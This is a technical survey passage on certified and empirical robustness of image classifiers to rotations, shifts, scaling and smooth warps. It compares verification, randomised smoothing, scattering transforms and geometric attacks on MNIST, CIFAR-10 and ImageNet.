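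The evidence for GeoRobust is empirical. In five single-parameter tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its verified accuracy equalled the accuracy under a dense grid search, for example 74.8% for CIFAR-10 rotations up to 10 degrees. This suggests that very narrow dips in the margin are rare on these networks, but a grid can miss such dips too, so the agreement does not rule them out.

The search is more clearly useful for finding failures, since every wrong label it finds is real. Wang and colleagues applied it to 18 ImageNet classifiers, combining rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% scaling. The most robust classifier was BEiT, a large vision transformer. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% on clean images to 65.6% under the warps that the search found, which is an upper bound on its true accuracy under all permitted warps.

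### What one certificate covers

A certificate from DeepG or its successors applies to one image, one trained network, one interpolation rule with its border fill, and one range of parameters. If an image of a 7 is certified for rotations up to 10 degrees with bilinear interpolation and black fill, the proof does not cover bicubic interpolation, a reflected border, or the same rotation with an added half-pixel shift. It also does not cover a photograph of the digit from a tilted camera, which involves no software rotation. Any change to the network's weights requires a new proof.

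In return, the certificate applies to the images that the software produces. g(θ) includes the interpolation and the border, so the proof does not need the separate error term for digital images that a scattering certificate requires.

Mallat's theorem covers every image and every displacement field with bounded first and second derivatives, but it cannot certify any particular image without a value for its constant. Verification certified 98 of 100 digits for rotations up to 30 degrees, slightly beyond the theorem's assumptions, since the gradient of a rotation's displacement field exceeds 1/2 from about 29 degrees. However, these rotations vary in only one parameter, and for free displacement fields the certified displacements remain below one pixel.

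These methods also work with fixed filters, such as the wavelets in a scattering classifier. A verifier could enclose the rotated copies of an image in a set and pass that set through the wavelet filters, absolute values and linear head, as long as it has bounds for the absolute value of a complex number. The certificate would then come from the bounds computed for that image and would not require the constant C.

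## Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it also works for networks too large for the verifiers in the previous section. The network classifies many randomly transformed copies of the image, and the method returns the most common class. The size of that class's majority determines how large a transformation the result can withstand.

### A vote over shifted copies

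Suppose a program shifts many copies of the handwritten 7 sideways, each by a random distance between −4 and 4 pixels, and the network labels each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If 90% of the copies are labelled "7" and 10% are labelled "1", it returns "7".

If someone shifts the picture by 1 pixel before the program receives it, the random copies correspond to shifts of the original between −3 and 5 pixels, which still covers seven eighths of the old range. In the worst case, the votes in the lost eighth were all for "7" and those in the new eighth are all for "1". The vote is then 77.5% to 22.5%, so "7" still wins.

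In general, let the random shifts be uniform between −λ and λ, and let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. A further shift by t replaces a fraction |t|/(2λ) of the copies, so the lead shrinks by at most |t|/λ. The label is safe if

|t| < λ (p_A − p_B),

which is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 pixels in the example.

If the random shifts follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction, the label is safe for every shift c with

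|c| < (σ/2) (z(p_A) − z(p_B)).

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 2 pixels and the same vote, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28, so the radius is 2.56 pixels. The worst case is a network that outputs "7" for all shifts on one side of a straight line and "1" for all others. A shift of 2.56 pixels towards that line splits the votes evenly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula for pixel noise, and Fischer and colleagues extended it to transformations whose parameters add up when the transformations are applied in succession.

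The vote shares are estimates from a finite sample, so *Position* (2025) states the formula with a lower confidence bound for the winner's share and an upper bound for the runner-up's. If the program takes 1 − p_A as the bound for the runner-up and accepts a failure probability of 0.001, 90 votes out of 100 give a radius of 1.5 pixels, while 90,000 out of 100,000 give 2.53. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of no more than 3.8σ. Certifying large shifts therefore requires large random shifts, and the network must be able to classify the shifted copies.

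### Rotations that do not add up

The argument assumes that randomly shifting an already shifted image gives the same result as shifting the original once by the combined amount. Whole-pixel shifts satisfy this if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Shifts with a reflected border do not, although *TSS* counts them as satisfying it. A row with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 loses the 4 when it moves one pixel to the right and back, whereas the combined shift of zero would keep it.

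Rotations with interpolation violate the assumption, because rotating an image twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles. The vote on a rotated image therefore uses copies that never occur in the vote on the original, and the network might label them differently.

Fischer and colleagues close this gap with a second vote. Let T_γ be rotation by γ with interpolation. They look for a number E such that

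‖T_β T_γ f − T_(β+γ) f‖ ≤ E

for the random angle β and every angle γ that an attacker may choose. For each randomly rotated copy, an inner vote over pixel noise then produces a label that cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of E. The copy that has been through two rotations and the copy that has been through one thus get the same label, and the radius formula applies to the outer vote over angles. If the bound E fails for a share ρ of the random angles, the formula uses p_A − ρ and p_B + ρ.

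The two votes multiply the number of classifier evaluations. For one MNIST digit, 200 random angles with 10,000 noisy copies each require 2 million evaluations. To keep E small, the program blackens everything outside a central circle and blurs the picture slightly before classifying it.

The paper offers three levels of guarantee. The heuristic version takes a vote over rotated copies of the image but ignores the interpolation error, so it provides no certificate. In tests on CIFAR-10, choosing the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 91% to 26%, while the smoothed classifier kept 85%.

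The distributional version estimates E from images whose unrotated originals are available. With a separate E for each test image, Fischer and colleagues certified 90% of MNIST images and 22% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 30 degrees. On ImageNet they certified 16%, but checked the error at only ten random attack angles per image, so the certificate formally covers random attacks and not all rotations in the range. These figures are corrected because the published version contained an implementation bug, which Fischer and colleagues thank the team behind *TSS* for pointing out.

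For the individual guarantee, the program receives only the rotated picture and must bound the error for every original that could have produced it. Each received pixel is a weighted average of up to four original pixels. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9, with a weight of 0.8 on the original pixel p and a total of 0.2 on its neighbours, whose values may be anything from 0 to 1. Then p is at least (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875. The program combines such limits over all pixels and possible angles, then repeats the calculation with the narrower ranges. This gives a range for each original pixel that must contain its value.

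The smoothed classifier correctly labelled 82% of MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees. In 81% of cases, the program could prove that the rotated digit had the same label as its unseen original. For shifts of up to one pixel along each axis, the proof succeeded in 59% of cases.

### Votes at a grid of angles

*TSS* avoids double rotation by not using random rotations. It rotates the picture to a grid of fixed angles and, at each one, takes a vote over Gaussian pixel noise. Each vote gives an ℓ2 radius within which the label cannot change. If every rotated picture between two grid angles lies within the radius of the picture at one of those angles, the label holds for the whole range. An earlier section used the same plan with a bound on the slope of the image, whereas *TSS* computes the distances between the rotated pictures.

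The distances also need a proof, because the angle varies continuously. Between neighbouring grid angles, the program computes the rotated picture at many intermediate angles and measures its squared distance from the picture at the nearer grid angle. It then adds an allowance for the angles it did not check, equal to the spacing of the intermediate angles times a bound on how fast the squared distance can change. This bound is the sum, over all pixels, of twice the product of the pixel's distance from the centre, the local contrast and the largest nearby brightness.

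In one CIFAR-10 setting, the network votes at 556 angles, while the program calculates distances at about 110,000. The distances take less than 2 seconds to calculate and don't depend on the network, so the program can reuse them for other networks. The votes take more computation, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle. That could mean about 5.6 million network evaluations, although the program stops each vote as soon as the radius is large enough.

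For rotations up to 30 degrees, *TSS* certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images, from samples of 500 each. On MNIST, it certified 97.4% for rotations up to 50 degrees. Despite its certificates, the smoothed classifier was only slightly more accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary network under the paper's strongest rotation attacks, at 37.8% against 37.0%. For scaling by up to 30%, it was less accurate, at 36.4% against 49.8%.

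### A random displacement for every pixel

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, apply the vote to arbitrary displacement fields. The program gives every pixel its own random displacement, computes the warped picture with bilinear interpolation and averages the network's class scores over many such pictures. If p_A and p_B are the two highest average scores, the label stays the same for every additional field ψ with

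‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ (p_A − p_B), if the random displacements are uniform between −λ and λ, or

‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) (z(p_A) − z(p_B)), if they are Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

A 32 × 32 picture has 2,048 displacement coordinates. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The proof for uniform displacements applies the argument about shifts to one coordinate at a time. Changing one coordinate by t replaces a fraction |t|/(2λ) of its random values, so the average score changes by at most |t|/(2λ). Over all coordinates, the change is at most ‖ψ‖₁/(2λ). The lead shrinks by at most twice that amount, which gives the first condition. For Gaussian displacements, z of the average score changes by at most ‖ψ‖₂/σ.

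The proof does not require a smooth field, a smooth image or a particular network, so the theorem covers jitter and tears as well as rotations. It also avoids the interpolation problem, because the additional field and the random one are added before a single interpolation. The certificate therefore covers an attacker who controls the deformation, as in a simulator, but not an image that arrives already rotated and interpolated.

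Because the ℓ2 norm adds up over all pixels, even a small uniform shift has a large norm. Moving every pixel of a 32 × 32 picture sideways by one pixel gives a field with norm √1,024 = 32, so a radius R covers a uniform shift of only R/32 pixel. (For a 2-pixel shift, the paper gives √2 times the square root of the number of pixels, but the factor should be 2.) The certificate is weak against uniform shifts because the random displacements are independent and largely cancel across the picture. Their average has a standard deviation of only σ/32, so the vote contains almost no copies in which the whole picture has moved.

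The ℓ1 version is even worse, because the same one-pixel shift has an ℓ1 norm of 1,024. With random displacements of up to 5 pixels, no certificate can cover a uniform shift of more than 0.005 pixels.

The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over all tested values of σ. The last column gives the largest δ for which the radius covers every field that moves each pixel by at most δ along each axis.

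| ℓ2 radius R | Certified accuracy | Uniform shift covered, in pixels | Arbitrary displacement δ covered, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 69.5% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 51.1% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 42.4% | 0.31 | 0.22 |

For fields that may move every pixel, the deterministic method of Ruoss and colleagues did better, certifying 47% at δ = 0.3 on a small network trained for the purpose. However, a radius of 10 also covers a field that moves one pixel by 10 pixels and leaves the rest in place.

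The result at radius 10 uses random displacements with a standard deviation of about 11 pixels, a third of the picture's width. Displacements this large destroy almost all shapes, but Alfarra and colleagues suggest that the classifier can still rely on colour. On MNIST, which has no colour, displacements with a standard deviation of about 4 pixels already reduce certified accuracy to 23% at radius 1.

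### Fewer random parameters

A second version of *DeformRS* randomises only the few parameters that define a rotation or shift. For rotations, it draws an angle between −λ and λ, and the label is guaranteed not to change for rotations up to λ(p_A − p_B). Alfarra and colleagues report that this version reached a certified accuracy of 39% on ImageNet for rotations up to 10 degrees. They used λ = 108 degrees, so the top class needs to lead the runner-up by only 9.3 percentage points in average score to get a 10-degree certificate. Accuracy on unrotated images was 40%, so almost every correct prediction had a certificate, and this low accuracy was the main limit on the certified result.

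For random rotations up to 90 degrees, their detailed results list 17% of ImageNet images as certified against rotations of 180 degrees. This is an error, because the formula cannot give a radius above 90 degrees in this setting. The row for 108 degrees, which matches the 39%, is consistent with the formula.

| Method | What varies at random | What the attacker supplies | CIFAR-10, up to 10° | ImageNet, up to 30° |
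|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, distributional | angle and pixel values | a rotated picture | 37% | 16%, random attacks only |
| *TSS* | pixel values | a rotated picture | 70.6% | 30.4% |
| *DeformRS* | angle | an angle | 91.8% | 34.8% |

*DeformRS* has the highest figures, but it assumes a weaker attacker, so the table does not show that it would certify more images under the other two methods' conditions.

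The same approach covers combinations of transformations through an affine field, which has six parameters and can rotate, scale, shear and shift the picture at once. For rotations up to 2 degrees combined with shearing up to 2%, *DeformRS* certified 91% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 54% for DeepG.

To cover smooth warps that are not affine, Alfarra and colleagues build the field from eight low-frequency cosine patterns and randomise their coefficients. These fields are closer to the smooth warps of the scattering theorem than single rotations are. At a radius of 0.2 in the coefficients, certified accuracy was 92% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that it is hard to interpret which deformations such a radius covers and show examples instead, in which the CIFAR-10 pictures have ripples.

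### Later results and the cost of a vote

Smoothing seems to have produced no new certified accuracies for rotated, shifted or scaled images in 2025 or 2026, so the figures above are several years old. *GSmooth* (2022) extended certificates to effects such as zoom blur and pixelation, but its results for rotation and scaling were slightly below those of *TSS*. *General Lipschitz* (2023) improved certificates for most of the transformations it tested, including a combination of contrast changes and shifts, but it requires transformations that compose exactly, which excludes interpolated rotations.

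More recent papers use smoothing for other purposes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works with large networks of any architecture, and cites Fischer and colleagues for geometric transformations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification against changes in pixel values. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses a geometric form of smoothing, averaging predictions over artificial views of a radar image, but tests it against attacks on pixel values.

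The time matters because every certificate needs a large sample. Alfarra and colleagues use 100 random copies to pick the class and 100,000 to estimate its score, with a failure probability of 0.001. A system that saves time by running the network only once loses the guarantee. Even predictions without a certificate are slow. Fischer and colleagues' heuristic version, with 1,000 copies, took about 5 seconds per ImageNet picture, mostly to produce the rotated copies.

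Hu and colleagues consider a certificate with any probability of failure unsuitable for security-critical uses, where they think a guarantee must be absolute. A developer can lower this probability by taking more samples but can't reduce it to zero. Whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the use, and other parts of a system may fail more often than that.

### Averaging over warps and averaging over positions

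The local averaging at the end of a scattering transform is also an average over shifts. If the window φ_J has no negative values and integrates to 1, each feature is the expected value of a wavelet envelope at one point when the image moves by a random distance with density φ_J. Both scattering and randomised smoothing are stable to shifts because moving a wide distribution slightly changes it little. The effect of a shift t is at most proportional to t/2^J for scattering and t/λ for smoothing. But the scattering transform computes its average exactly with one convolution, so it needs no sampling and has no failure probability.

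Scattering averages the features before they reach the trained head, so a certificate depends on the head's weights and on the unknown constant C. Smoothing averages the final scores. The bound ‖ψ‖₁/(2λ) from *DeformRS* is also a deformation-stability bound, but it has an explicit constant and applies to the output of any trained network.

However, it measures the field by its ℓ2 norm, which is less useful. The ripple from earlier sections, 1 pixel high on a 28 × 28 picture, has an ℓ2 norm of about 20 whether its period is 28 pixels or 7. Mallat's bound is much smaller for the longer period because it accounts for the gradient. Randomising a single angle removes the dependence on the number of pixels, but the resulting certificate covers only rotations, not the ripple.

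Averaging over a wide range of transformations can also reduce accuracy in both methods. When Alfarra and colleagues increased the random rotations on CIFAR-10 from 54 to 162 degrees, accuracy on unrotated pictures fell from 93.1% to 88.1%, while certified accuracy at 45 degrees rose from 82.7% to 85.8%.

The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, so a developer could apply it to a scattering transform with a trained head and obtain certificates without knowing C. The transform's stability would help only indirectly, by making the scores of the randomly warped copies agree more often, which would increase the certified radius. Alfarra and colleagues tested only ResNets, so their results do not show how large that increase would be.

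## What attacks and measurements show about warped images

An attack is a search for a change to an image that alters its predicted label. Finding one refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed search may have missed one, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Pixel attacks on scattering classifiers

Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, trained a linear classifier on scattering features of ImageNet photographs, with an averaging window of 16 pixels, and it labelled 17.4% of test images correctly. To attack it, they moved every pixel value up or down by the same amount ε, in the direction that favoured a chosen wrong class, and looked for the smallest ε that produced that class. In the one example they show, a photograph of a tiger cat, recognised with probability 0.35, became a "magnetic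 compass" with probability 0.02 at ε = 0.15. They conclude that a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the features is not enough for robustness when the classifier is linear.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by 0.15 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58. A nonexpansive transform allows the features to move just as far, and large weights in the classifier head can turn a much smaller movement into a new label. Oyallon and colleagues' example, which uses an ε of 0.15, is weak evidence about how often such attacks succeed, since they report no success rate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that ε is also almost five times the limit of 8/255 that later studies commonly use. The attack adds noise instead of warping the photograph, so it does not test the deformation-stability theorem.

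Five years later, Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, reported that scattering features can resist pixel attacks if the network adds random noise to the features. They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a scattering transform, added Gaussian noise to its output and trained the remaining layers on CIFAR-10. They compared it with a network whose first layer is modeled on the macaque visual cortex, with filters and noise fitted to recordings of neurons. A third network had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacked images.

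The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, some of which need no gradients.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering, noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
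| Fitted to monkey data | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack is normally a stronger test than PGD, as it was for the adversarially trained network. It was weaker for both noisy networks, so it must have missed harmful changes that PGD found. The lower figure in each row is the tighter upper limit on worst-case accuracy. That limit is 24.8% for scattering with noise, close to the 26.2% for adversarial training and well above the 9.5% for the network fitted to monkey data.

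These limits do not prove the ranking, since a better attack might reduce the scattering figure below 9.5%. Random noise makes gradients unreliable, so Su and Kempe averaged ten gradients at every PGD step, but more samples or steps could still find further failures. The original work on the monkey-inspired network reported robustness comparable to adversarial training, but it used much weaker attacks, with a sixteenth of Su and Kempe's pixel budget.

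Without noise, the scattering network had almost no robustness, in line with the ImageNet example. Adding noise after a layer of fixed random filters didn't help, and accuracy under PGD was 0.04% at a noise level of 0.35. However, the same noise level may be mild for one set of filters and severe for another, because their outputs differ in size. For scattering, noise of 0.2 also lowered ordinary accuracy by 30 percentage points.

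A vote over many noisy copies of the features would turn this design into randomised smoothing. If the transform is nonexpansive, a perturbation moves the features no farther than it moves the pixels, so the Gaussian formula from the previous section would give a certified pixel radius. Su and Kempe measured only accuracy under attack.

### Scattering variants and unfamiliar images

Measurements on warped digits come closer to the theorem. In *Riesz feature representation*, Barisin, Angulo and colleagues (2024) replaced the wavelets with the Riesz transform, a filter that responds to edges in the same way at every scale. Like scattering, their method repeatedly filters the image and takes absolute values, then averages over the whole image. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on these features from digits of one size and tested it on digits of other sizes.

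| Enlargement of the digit | Gradient of the displacement field | Ordinary convolutional network | Riesz features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 1.19 | 0.16 | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| 1.41 | 0.29 | 85.4% | 95.1% |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 36.8% | 95.1% |
| 4.00 | 0.75 | 14.5% | 95.1% |

The ordinary network was still more accurate than the one with built-in stability on images enlarged by 19%, a change with almost twice the gradient of a 5-degree rotation. The network with built-in stability was more accurate only for larger changes. Doubling an image's size has a gradient of exactly 1/2, the limit in Mallat's theorem.

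The comparison gives the Riesz features an advantage, because Barisin and colleagues first cropped each image to a box around the digit, while the ordinary network received the full frame. Cropping keeps the proportion of digit to background constant. A trained network can also handle changes in size without a fixed transform. One that processes 17 rescaled copies of the image and averages the results scored 99.4% on digits of double size.

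These tests cover scaling but not rotation or shear. Barisin and colleagues cite the experiments in *Parametric Scattering Networks* for those, where trained wavelets were as stable to all three transformations as the standard ones.

In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of change, using test images from different hospitals or countries than the 1,000 training images. They combined scattering features with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The method can handle classification, but in their experiments it predicts quantities, such as the number of cell-nucleus pixels in a tissue image.

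On the tissue images, the typical error was 392 pixels with scattering features and 447 with features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled photographs. The results varied by almost 50 pixels between random splits of the data, so the advantage of scattering features is uncertain. In estimating wealth from satellite images, DINOv2 features did better, with an error of 0.53 against 0.64 for scattering features. Neither result tests stability to warps, because a new staining method or a different landscape is not a displacement of the original image.

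### The smallest harmful transformation

Some studies search for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label. Fawzi and Frossard measure a transformation's size by gradually shifting or turning the image and adding up the small pixel distances between successive versions. They take the length of the shortest such path and divide it by the image's norm. Their method, Manitest, checks a grid of transformations from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that changes the label. A classifier's score is the average size of these label-changing transformations over many images, so a higher score means greater robustness.

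The MNIST comparison covered two support vector machines, a convolutional network, and a scattering classifier that matches features to a statistical model of each class.

| | Linear support vector machine | Nonlinear support vector machine | Convolutional network | Scattering classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score for shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
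| Score for rotation and scaling | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score for all three combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

For a digit with norm 9 and slope norm 6, as in earlier examples, a sideways shift of one pixel adds about 0.47 to the path, so scores of 1.7 and 2.1 correspond to shifts of about 3.6 and 4.5 pixels. The scattering classifier scored higher than the convolutional network for shifts and slightly higher for all three transformations combined, but not for rotation and scaling without shifts. This fits the form of Mallat's bound, in which a wider averaging window reduces only the displacement term. However, the two classifiers also have different heads, so the features may not be the cause of the difference.

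The grid is too coarse to test robustness to small rotations. Neighbouring angles are π/20 radians (9 degrees) apart, so the search would miss a 5-degree rotation that changes the label. The scores therefore tend to overstate robustness for all four classifiers.

Training data had as much effect as the design of the features. When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly shifted, rotated and scaled digits to the training set, the nonlinear support vector machine's combined score rose by about 50%. It then scored higher than the convolutional network, which had no such extra data, and about the same as the scattering classifier.

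On CIFAR-10, they tested convolutional networks with one, two and three layers. Adding the third layer reduced test error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the score considerably, so accuracy and robustness to transformations can change at different rates. Even for the three-layer network, scores were much lower than on MNIST, and a typical harmful transformation was hardly visible.

Manitest becomes slow when several kinds of transformation combine, because its grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a guided search called ManiFool. It computes which pixel changes would most reduce the predicted class's lead over a rival, applies the small rotation, shift or scaling that comes closest to producing them, and repeats until the label changes. After trying several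 rival classes, it keeps the smallest transformation it found.

On 1,000 MNIST digits, with shifts, rotations and scaling combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5. Their estimates of the size of the smallest harmful transformation were almost equal, at 1.26 and 1.25. For shifts alone, ManiFool's estimate was 1.68 and Manitest's was 1.54. A search can overestimate the size of the smallest harmful shift but not underestimate it, so ManiFool must have missed some smaller harmful shifts.

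The speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to test networks trained on ImageNet. Within each family of networks, deeper versions were more robust, but ResNet-18 was less robust than VGG-16, an older network with fewer layers. The networks ranked differently when the transformations were random instead of the most harmful ones, so average-case tests cannot replace worst-case tests.

Training on the harmful transformations ManiFool finds can also improve a network. One extra training pass over CIFAR-10 images transformed this way raised a network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 for random transformations of similar size and 1.10 for unchanged images. Some of the gain may only reflect ManiFool becoming worse at finding harmful transformations for this network. But the network also made fewer errors on random transformations, which do not depend on ManiFool, so at least part of the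 improvement is real. After five passes, accuracy on unchanged images was 0.6% lower.

### Harmful smooth fields

Rotations, shifts and scalings are a tiny part of the displacement fields that Mallat's theorem covers. To search the rest, let g(x) be the rate at which the predicted class's lead grows with the brightness at pixel x. For a small field τ, the lead changes by approximately

−Σ g(x) ∇f(x) · τ(x),

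with the sum over all pixels. The most effective arrows therefore lie along the slope of the brightness, and they are longest where the picture has a steep edge and the network is sensitive. They can point in very different directions at neighbouring pixels, so a search for smooth fields has to blur them.

The attack by Alaifari and colleagues builds its field from a series of such small deformations. On average, a maximum displacement of just over one pixel on MNIST and about half that on ImageNet was enough to fool the networks, so they are not robust to all fields of that size. The attack was tested on trained convolutional networks, so the result does not show how a scattering classifier would respond.

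### One-pixel shifts in large models

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the simplest warp on much larger models. They took a 224 × 224 crop from a 256 × 256 photograph and moved the crop by whole pixels. A horizontal shift of one pixel removes a column of the scene at one side and adds a new column at the other, as when a camera turns slightly. Whole-pixel shifts require no interpolation, so any instability comes from the classifier or the new content at the border.

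There are finitely many whole-pixel shifts within a fixed range, so a classifier can be tested on all of them. For example, moving the crop by at most one pixel in each direction gives nine images, including the original. Testing all nine shows for certain whether the classifier gives them all the same label, but doesn't prove anything about a half-pixel shift.

The table shows how often the label changed on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Open-CLIP was trained on two billion pairs of images and captions. AFC is a network whose output does not change at all under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other.

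| Model | Accuracy | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| Open-CLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure, a significant change for about 40% of images, but this refers to the features, not the labels. Shifman and Weiss used the features to find each image's most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then counted how often a one-pixel shift changed the match. If two pictures are almost equally similar to the image, a tiny change in the features can swap them, so the 40% doesn't show that the features moved far.

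A changed label is not always a new error, because the original label may have been wrong. DINOv2 was 84.1% accurate and changed its label for 6.6% of images, so its accuracy under the worst one-pixel shift was between 77.5% and 84.1%. The tested models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

AFC's guarantee is exact for cyclic shifts, but a real camera movement brings in new pixels at the border. Under such movements, the predicted label changed for 2.7% of images.

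The remedy in the last row of the table needs no retraining. Before classification, a program scores every smaller crop of the picture using only the pixels inside it, and passes on the crop with the highest score. After a shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the classifier receives exactly the same input. If there are 85 possible positions along each axis, shifts of up to one pixel extend this to 87 positions in total, of which 83 are available after every shift. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that it is available after every shift is (83/87)² ≈ 91%, which matches the bound in the paper.

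Like a deformation-stability bound, this guarantee doesn't depend on the trained classifier. But it gives a probability over images, so it cannot certify a particular one. Averaging features makes them change gradually as the picture moves. Crop selection instead keeps them identical until a different crop is selected, at which point they may change abruptly.

### Does stability go with accuracy?

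*Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* examined whether more accurate networks are also more stable to smooth warps. Stability to warps alone was not strongly related to accuracy. The study therefore divided the average squared change in a network's output under random smooth warps by the change under random noise of the same pixel norm. This ratio R is about 1 before training. For 15 network architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately

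0.2 √R.

A network with R = 0.04 would have an error of about 4%, and one with R = 0.01 an error of about 2%.

The relationship is a correlation, so lowering R might not improve a network. R can also fall because a network becomes more sensitive to noise, without becoming more stable to warps. R averages over random warps, so it can be low even if every image has a harmful warp.

The result suggests why stability alone is a poor design goal. A classifier that gives every picture the same scores is perfectly stable but useless. A good classifier has to ignore warps while responding to differences between classes, and wider averaging can weaken its response to both. Oyallon and colleagues reconstructed 256 × 256 pixel photographs from their scattering features. The reconstructions were good with averaging windows of up to 16 pixels. At 32 pixels some corners and edges were missing, and at 128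 pixels little remained except texture.

Fichera and colleagues found a similar drawback in prediction. One task was to predict the number of pixels in a skin lesion. Increasing the window from 8 to 32 pixels raised the typical error from 543 to 584 pixels, even though the number of pixels in a lesion doesn't depend on its position.

Built-in stability is most useful when training data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, Oyallon and colleagues compared a learned network with a hybrid that replaces the early layers with a scattering transform. With 500 training images, the hybrid's accuracy was 54.7% and the learned network's was 46.5%. With the full 50,000, the learned network was ahead, 95.7% to 93.1%. This result and the effect of extra transformed digits in the Manitest experiment suggest that data can replace much of what the scattering transform's fixed filters provide.

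### Worst-case accuracy and certified accuracy

A classifier's worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best available attack. Where no attack figure exists, accuracy on unrotated images is a looser upper limit. The table compares these limits for results from the two previous sections.

| Test | Certified | Upper limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotations up to 30°, Super-DeepG | 98% | 98% (unrotated images) | 0% |
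| CIFAR-10, rotations up to 10°, Super-DeepG | 65% | 74% (unrotated images) | 9% |
| TinyImageNet, rotations up to 5°, Super-DeepG | 18% | 59% (unrotated images) | 41% |
| ImageNet, rotations up to 30°, *TSS* | 30.4% | 37.8% (attacks) | 7.4% |

An image can be undecided because the attack missed a harmful rotation or because the proof was too conservative. In *TSS*, for example, the certified radius assumes the least favourable classifier consistent with the vote, and the real classifier is usually more robust. For TinyImageNet, much of the 41% may come from rotations that change the label, since the network was not trained for geometric robustness. Attacking the same network would show how much of the 41% these rotations explain.

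The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can look much larger when the two figures come from different classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with rotations up to 30 degrees, one smoothed classifier from Fischer and colleagues kept 85% accuracy under the worst of 100 random rotations, while another had a certified accuracy of 22%. The certified classifier also had to withstand heavy pixel noise, because the proof relies on that noise to cover interpolation errors. The 63-point difference therefore includes the accuracy lost to the noise and does not measure how many harmful rotations the random search missed.

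For free displacement fields, attacks succeed at displacements fairly close to those at which certification mostly fails. On a robustly trained MNIST network, Ruoss and colleagues' certified accuracy fell to 5% when each pixel could move 0.9 pixels along each axis. The harmful fields that Alaifari and colleagues found on other MNIST networks had largest displacements only slightly above 0.9 pixels. Looser bounds explain some of the fall in certified accuracy, but many digits probably can't be certified at displacements of about one pixel because a harmful field exists.
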